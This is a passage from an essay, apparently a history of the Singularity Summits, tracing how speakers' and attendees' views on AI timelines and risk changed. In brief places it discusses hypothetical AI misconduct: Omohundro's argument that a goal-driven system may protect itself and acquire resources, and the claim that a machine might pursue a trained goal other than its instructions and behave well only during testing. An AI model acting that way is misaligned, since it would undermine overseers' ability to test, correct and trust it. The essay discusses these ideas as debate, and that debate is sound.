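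In July, Muehlhauser (2012) conceded in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* that the complaint about endorsements was "generally true". He said that, as far as he knew, the institute had not tried very hard to get any, but was now starting to. He also defended the Summit as a "mainstream-aimed conference" that brought in people who later made significant contributions, such as Chalmers and Tomer Kagan, a donor who had joined the institute's board. This is a better defence than a list of famous speakers would have been, because it shows what people did after attending.

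Muehlhauser cited the latest edition of the leading AI textbook, which Norvig co-wrote, as better evidence than the three celebrity endorsements on the institute's donation page. The book devotes several pages to AI risk and Friendly AI, and discusses the work of Yudkowsky and Omohundro. Those pages helped the institute more than Norvig's name on a list of past speakers, because students could learn the argument from them. However, discussing a risk in a textbook is not an endorsement of the institute.

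## Did the exchanges change anyone's views?

Several speakers changed their minds about AI after the Summits, Hofstadter most dramatically, but none seems to have credited a Summit for the change. The best evidence that a Summit changed anyone's mind comes from an audience member.

Showing that a Summit changed someone's mind requires a record of their views before and after, and evidence that the Summit caused the change. That evidence is the hardest to find, because so much else happened in AI. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many people revised their opinions within months, whether or not they had attended a Summit. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks led to today's language models, said in 2023 that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. If a Summit speaker changed his mind at the same time and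 for similar reasons, the Summit probably had little influence.

Records from the time are also more reliable than memories. In Kahneman's Summit story about the logician, "never" meant at least 20 years. When he retold it in Edge (2019), he named the logician as Yehoshua Bar-Hillel but gave the figure as 50 years. People can misremember their own old forecasts in the same way.

### Hofstadter

Hofstadter's statements about machine intelligence go back more than forty years:

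| When | What he said |
|---|---|
| 1979 | Only a generally intelligent program would be able to beat everyone at chess |
| About 1993 | Wrote an essay called "Who will be we, in 2493?" |
| A few years later | Changed the year in the title to 2093 |
| 2008 | Doubted that the singularity would happen in the next couple of centuries |
| 2014 | Told Google researchers that he was terrified |
| 2022 | Wrote that there were "no concepts" behind GPT-3's answers |
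| 2023 | Thought machines might eclipse people in five years, or perhaps twenty |
| 2025 | Wondered whether to change the year in the title to 2033 |

Hofstadter's worries started well before the first Summit. Mitchell describes them in her 2019 book, *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, which opens with a meeting at Google in May 2014. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who worked on machine intelligence there, had invited Hofstadter to speak to about 20 of the company's AI engineers. Hofstadter told them he was terrified, and Mitchell saw that they had no idea why. He was more afraid that AI would turn out to be easy than that it would attack people. He told her that if a small chip could do what Chopin did, it would destroy his sense of what humanity was about.

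Hofstadter traced the fear to two much older programs, Deep Blue and EMI. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 without any general intelligence, which refuted his 1979 prediction. EMI composed music in the style of famous composers. At the Eastman School of Music, Hofstadter had a pianist play two mazurkas, one by EMI and one by Chopin, and many of the teachers there got them the wrong way round.

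Kurzweil influenced Hofstadter too, but through his books. Mitchell has said that reading them made Hofstadter worry and led him to organise his symposia on the subject. The first was in 1999, seven years before the two men spoke at the Summit. At Google, Hofstadter was still very sceptical of Kurzweil's scenarios, but he thought they might be wrong only about the timescale.

In 2023 the game designer Amy Jo Kim interviewed Hofstadter for her podcast. In the episode, *Doug Hofstadter*, he says he had expected machines to take hundreds of years to approach the human mind, and had never imagined them overtaking it. He describes the shock of finding that "some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". He attributes this to Deep Blue, the programs that beat the best Go players, better machine translation, and then systems that could answer difficult questions and write poetry.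 He doesn't mention the Summit.

He also explains why he now takes the models' words seriously. In the 1960s he wrote a program that built grammatical sentences from randomly chosen words. The sentences were meaningless because nothing tied the words to the world. He came to think that symbols get their meaning by tracking real things consistently over a long time, and he thinks the words of today's models do this a great deal. The models still make terrible mistakes, such as ChatGPT's "proof" that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd, although *n* = 1 gives 4. But he argues that meaning implies ideas, ideas imply thinking, and thinking implies some degree of consciousness.

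The last step is the weakest, because Koch, for example, could agree that a model thinks and still deny that it experiences anything. But Hofstadter's fear doesn't depend on that step, since an unconscious machine could overtake people just as easily.

It also surprised him that signals in a language model travel in only one direction, because he had built his theory of the self on loops. The signals do go one way while the model works out its next word, but the model then adds that word to the text and reads the text again, so its output loops back. The models may therefore be weaker evidence against his theory than he supposed.

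Hofstadter had said years earlier that quick success in AI would make him fear that human minds were not deep. He later accepted that consequence, telling Kim that perhaps the mind was not so mysterious after all and that he felt "extremely inferior".

His essay in *The Atlantic* that July sounds quite different from the interview. Someone had asked GPT-4 to explain, in Hofstadter's voice, why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. According to The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023), he called the result a travesty and said it was an illusion that machines could validly replace human authors. Mill (2023), in *Hofstadter on LLMs*, quotes him calling such models "repellent and threatening to humanity", partly because they flood the world with fakery. The two are compatible, since GPT-4 could imitate Hofstadter badly and still be a sign of much better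 imitations to come. But a reader of the essay alone would not have guessed that he expected machines to overtake people soon.

Before 2023, Hofstadter was more dismissive of AI in public than in private. His remark that GPT-3 lacked concepts appeared in *The Economist*. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* points out that his criticisms of such models circulated widely, while he had been voicing alarm privately since at least 2014. He did change his views in 2023, especially about timing, but part of the change was saying publicly what he had feared for years.

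Hofstadter has not returned to his earlier view. In *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza* (Horgan, 2025), Horgan, also a former Summit speaker, asks him whether a singularity is coming. Hofstadter replies that it is "very possible", that he can't give a time frame, and that he is very frightened. He compares humanity to a driver who enters thick fog and presses harder on the accelerator.

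### Norvig

Norvig may appear to have changed his views, because his textbook discusses AI risk and he has said that AGI already exists. He and Stuart Russell published the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* in December 2009, two years after his first Summit talk. It considers the possibility that AI could end the human race and mentions Omohundro's suggestion that even a chess program might be dangerous. It also describes Yudkowsky's proposal that designers should build in friendliness from the start, while allowing for flaws in their design and for changes in the machine as it learns.

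Omohundro spoke at the same Summit as Norvig in 2007, so the meeting could have had some influence. But the 2003 edition had already discussed Good's ultra-intelligent machine and the singularity, and Russell may have written the new pages in the third edition. The third edition also raises a doubt like Norvig's about growth curves, warning that technologies have so far followed an S-shaped curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off.

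In October 2023 Norvig and Agüera y Arcas published an essay arguing that AGI is already here. They admitted that current models have many flaws, but argued that they are general because the same model can discuss almost any topic, perform many kinds of task, use many languages and follow new instructions. They compared these models to ENIAC, the computer completed in 1945, which was slow and had very little memory but could in principle run any program. In Digital Disruption's *AGI Is Here*, Norvig says the change from specific to general programs happened in about 2022.

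Norvig's view has changed less than the title of his article with Agüera y Arcas suggests. He told the Summit in 2007 that AGI would not arrive on a particular day and that people would recognise it only with hindsight. He and Agüera y Arcas now think people are slow to recognise it. Norvig told Digital Disruption that if today's chatbot had suddenly appeared in 1990, everyone would have agreed that it was AGI, but people resist the idea because it came gradually.

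He still doesn't believe in a hard takeoff, because people got used to having the world's information in their pockets and he thinks they will get used to AI in the same way. That is a good prediction of how people will feel if progress is gradual, but it doesn't show that progress will stay gradual once machines do the research.

Norvig did change his mind about how to build AI. As a graduate student in 1980, he thought researchers had some idea how to handle grammar and definitions, but that what goes on in a reader's head would be the hard part. In 2007, he put probabilistic first-order logic at the top of his list of requirements. He learned that it was unnecessary by seeing researchers build language models, which start with little more than mechanisms for attention and learning and then process billions of words. "And it worked," he says, adding that almost nobody, himself included,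 had anticipated it.

On risk he is mildly optimistic. He expects bad things to happen but thinks that the good will outweigh them.

### Brooks

Brooks changed his mind about exponential curves, but because of the iPod rather than the exchanges at the Summits. At the 2007 Summit he predicted that an iPod's capacity would go on doubling every year. In a 2017 article on the "seven deadly sins" of AI predictions, which he discussed with Econlib (2018), he listed trusting exponentials as one of the sins and used the iPod as his example.

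He also became more openly sceptical of superintelligence. He told Econlib that he couldn't argue with people like Bostrom, because whenever he suggested a limit they replied that the machine would be more powerful than he could imagine. He compared them to Isaac Newton holding an iPhone. Not knowing how it worked, Newton wouldn't guess that it needed charging, and might well ask whether it could turn lead into gold. This is a good objection to anyone who treats AI as magic, but to be dangerous a machine only needs to be better than people at a few things that matter, such as planning and persuasion.

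Since 2018 Brooks has published dated predictions and marked them every January. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the latest edition, Brooks (2026) concludes that they "held up pretty well" but were slightly too optimistic overall. His best prediction was that the next big thing in AI would appear between 2023 and 2027, and that someone had already written the key paper. Language models fitted, since researchers at Google had published the design behind them in 2017, though Brooks admits he had no idea that language models would be the next big thing.

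Most of Brooks's other predictions are harder to get wrong. In many, he predicts only that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, so he is right if it happens later or never. He also scores his own predictions and has to decide what counts. For example, he points out that Waymo's driverless taxis still get help from people watching remotely, so they fall short of what companies were promising in 2018.

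In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) lists 19 predictions that are still open. The boldest are that no robot will seem as intelligent and faithful as a dog before 2048, and that none will understand people as a six-year-old does before 2050. Neither has been tested much yet.

### Mitchell

An exchange of views did affect Mitchell, but it took place at a private meeting at Google in 2014, two years after her Summit talk. She had found Kurzweil's books largely ridiculous and thought that human-level general AI was more than a century away. Hearing people she respected say it might take 30 years made her wonder whether she was underestimating AI.

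Mitchell remained critical. In June 2023 she and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued at a Munk Debate in Toronto that AI research does not pose an existential threat. They debated the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark. She thought scenarios of existential threat were speculative and distracted people from harm that AI was already doing.

By July 2026, when she recorded Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), her view had become more complicated. She says she "never would've dreamed" that training on huge amounts of text and images could achieve so much. About five years earlier, she had told the same interviewer that AI systems couldn't transfer their skills. For example, a system that had mastered an Atari game had to learn it again if you moved the paddle a few pixels. Now she isn't sure what transfer would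 mean for a system whose training covers almost everything.

She also no longer describes understanding as a single barrier that a machine either crosses or doesn't. She mentions a philosopher who has distinguished 25 types of understanding, and her own group now studies several dimensions of it separately. A chatbot can write a coherent short story, for instance, and then make strange mistakes when you ask about the story. Her newer account is better because it allows a machine to understand some things well and others badly.

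Her doubts about benchmarks have not changed. She describes a system that seemed good at reading diagrams in scientific papers, but could still answer the questions after researchers removed the diagrams. It had picked up accidental links between the wording and the answers. She compares this to Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that tapped out the answers to sums. The horse had been reading people's faces, and it failed when the questioner didn't know the answer.

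Mitchell's other favourite example is radiology. Hinton predicted in 2016 that AI would replace radiologists within five years, and ten years later there is a shortage of them. This is a good reason not to infer from a test score that a system can do a job, but it is weak evidence of what the systems understand, since a job can survive for many other reasons.

Mitchell said that she would be worried if she were a student today. Her son, who is doing a PhD in machine learning, fears that AI will soon do all the research and improve itself, which is close to Good's intelligence explosion. Mitchell did not dismiss the idea, and said she didn't know whether she would think the same in his position.

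### Marcus and Pinker

Marcus doubts that current methods will lead to AGI but worries about what will happen if it is built. He began warning about this in October 2013, in a *New Yorker* article about James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*. He wrote that machines would probably be smarter than people at almost everything before the end of the century. He also singled out an argument Barrat had taken from Omohundro, that any sufficiently intelligent system with a goal may try to protect itself and acquire resources, because both help with almost any goal.

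Omohundro worked on this argument around the time of his 2007 Summit talk, so an idea from the Summits may have reached Marcus indirectly. But Marcus credited the book, and there is no good record of what he thought about AI risk when he spoke in 2009.

Marcus is still sceptical that AGI is close. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he says that it won't arrive in 2026 or 2027. He also counts sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. None of this conflicts with his warnings, since a technology can be dangerous even if it is far off.

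Pinker has argued at length against predictions of AI doom since publishing *Enlightenment Now* in 2018. He says these scenarios require people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. The machine would also have to be clever enough to rewire brains but stupid enough to cause a catastrophe by misunderstanding an instruction.

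Pinker does not seem to have changed his mind, and his position develops what he wrote in 2008. The second half of his argument is much weaker than the first. A machine could understand its instructions perfectly and still not follow them, because its training had given it a different goal. Pinker is right that sensible engineers test things, but companies in a race might not test enough, and a clever machine might behave well only during the tests.

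### Kahneman, Cowen and Horgan

Kahneman's remarks on AI became much bolder. In the 2019 comment that Edge printed, he criticised both hype and careless debunking. He reminded debunkers of the AI winter, when funding and interest collapsed, and blamed it on "two brilliant people" who had proved what a one-layer perceptron could not do.

He was referring to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book on an early kind of neural network. A one-layer perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and switches on if the total is above a threshold *θ*. Suppose you want it to switch on when exactly one of two inputs is on. When both inputs are off the total is 0, so *θ* can't be negative. When only one is on, its weight alone has to exceed *θ*. Therefore

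*w*₁ > *θ* and *w*₂ > *θ*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*θ* ≥ *θ*

When both inputs are on, the total is above the threshold and the perceptron switches on when it shouldn't. The proof is correct, but a network with a second layer solves the problem easily. Kahneman simplified the history, since funders had other disappointments, but he was right to warn that a proof that one design can't do something is very little evidence about the next design.

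In May 2021 Daniel Kahneman told the *Guardian* that "clearly AI is going to win" against human intelligence and that it wasn't even close. He thought adjusting to this would be a problem for his children and grandchildren. The forecast was surprisingly confident, given that in 2012 he had expressed grave doubts about long-term prediction of any kind. He gave no sign that the Summit had influenced it.

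Cowen went further than most of the enthusiasts. In April 2025 he wrote on his blog that he thought OpenAI's model o3 was AGI. But he has also guessed that AI will add only about half a percentage point a year to economic growth, because so much of the economy is slow to change. If growth would otherwise be 2% a year, the economy after forty years would be about 22% larger than it would have been without AI, which is a large gain but hardly a singularity. He could now agree with Vassar that people can build AGI and still disagree with him about what happens next.

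Horgan came to understand Yudkowsky's views better but was not persuaded by them. In 2008 he had taken Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil, a mistake he had corrected by the time he interviewed him for Scientific American in 2016. In that interview, Horgan asked why he was wrong to call the singularity an escapist fantasy. Yudkowsky answered that you can't forecast facts by psychoanalysing the people who believe in them.

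### Kurzweil and the institute

Kurzweil has kept his two most famous dates. In 1999 he predicted human-level AI for 2029, and in 2005 he predicted the singularity for 2045. He repeated both predictions in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Wood reports that Vinge also kept to his old forecast, telling the 2008 Summit that he expected a singularity by 2030, barring major disasters.

Refusing to change a date can be reasonable. Kurzweil's 2029 now looks far more plausible than it did in 2006, and more plausible than Hofstadter's couple of centuries. But Kurzweil has pushed back his forecast about ageing. In 2006 he expected medicine to be adding a year to life expectancy every year by about 2021. By 2024 he was saying the early 2030s, probably because 2021 had passed without this happening.

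Kurzweil has marked his own predictions generously. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and judged 86% of them correct or nearly so. When Stuart Armstrong organised volunteers to mark a larger set in 2013, they judged fewer than half true. Neither exercise led him to revise his main dates.

The institute's move away from exponential trends mostly came before the critics spoke. In 1996, as a teenager, Yudkowsky had used Moore's law in an essay about the singularity. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years while people do the research. Once AIs running on those computers take over, the next doubling takes two years, but then the researchers are twice as fast, so the following one takes one year, then six months, and so on:

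2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

On these assumptions, computing speed becomes infinite within four years. The sum is correct, but the argument assumes that each doubling takes the researchers the same amount of work and that there are no physical limits.

By the 2007 Summit, Yudkowsky was agnostic about whether technology was accelerating at all. Hofstadter's criticism of Kurzweil's curves at the 2006 Summit, sixteen months earlier, could in theory have influenced him, but the press release for that Summit had already listed the intelligence explosion as Yudkowsky's subject, and Good's argument for such an explosion does not depend on a growth curve. Critics had a clearer influence in print. In 2012 Muehlhauser and Salamon cited Kahneman's research and Nordmann's attack on the singularity to explain why they avoided detailed scenarios. Nordmann never spoke at a Summit, and Kahneman had not yet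 done so.

The institute later moved much further, towards the position of the critics it had found most awkward. Hibbard had wanted international treaties in 2006, and McKibben had wanted people to refuse the technology. In 2023 Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on training the most powerful AI systems. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued again for an international halt in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

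Yudkowsky and Soares changed their minds about what to do because AI had advanced much faster than research on controlling it, and there is no sign that a Summit speaker persuaded them. They did not adopt McKibben's view that even technology that worked as intended would spoil human life, which he argued again in his 2019 book *Falter*. They would like superhuman AI if somebody could make it safe, but they think nobody can do so in time.

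### People in the audience

David Wood, who worked in the smartphone industry, wrote the day after the 2008 Summit that his "main realisation" from attending was that the singularity would enter mainstream discussion and stay there. He also came away with a better opinion of Kurzweil, whom he had sometimes thought prone to exaggeration. Unlike any of the speakers, Wood describes his views before and after the Summit and attributes the change to it.

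The change in Wood's views was modest. He had not decided that the singularity would happen, which he called "a slightly different question". He had also discussed the subject with a transhumanist group in London, so he was hardly an outsider. If the debate with Horgan affected him, it moved him towards the advocate, Kurzweil, whose reply impressed him. Wood expected that within a few years a business plan without a section on the singularity would look incompetent. That prediction was too early. Companies do now worry about AI in their plans, but it took them well over a decade, and few mention the singularity.

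Another speaker that day, Pete Estep, who ran a foundation for improving human memory, told the audience he couldn't judge whether a singularity within 20 years was feasible. He thought it was enough that it might be near. Wood found the talk one of the most thought-provoking of the day, but he doesn't say whether it changed anyone's estimate.

Karnofsky is the best-documented doubter to have attended, and he was still unconvinced two years after the 2010 Summit. In 2016 he published a post about three issues he had changed his mind about, including the importance of AI risk. By then Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he helped to found, had begun to fund work on it. The Summit is unlikely to have caused the change, since it took place six years earlier.

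The 2010 Summit had one large effect on the field. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, were looking for an investor and used the event to meet Thiel, who became one of the company's first major backers. All three already took advanced AI seriously, so the meeting led to funding and contacts rather than a change in their views.

Nobody seems to have published a survey of what Summit audiences thought before and after the talks. The organisers of the Munk Debate did poll their audience. About two-thirds agreed beforehand that AI research posed an existential threat, and the share was a few percentage points lower afterwards. Such a poll shows only the net change. A fall of three points could mean that three people in a hundred changed their minds, or that thirteen moved one way and ten the other.
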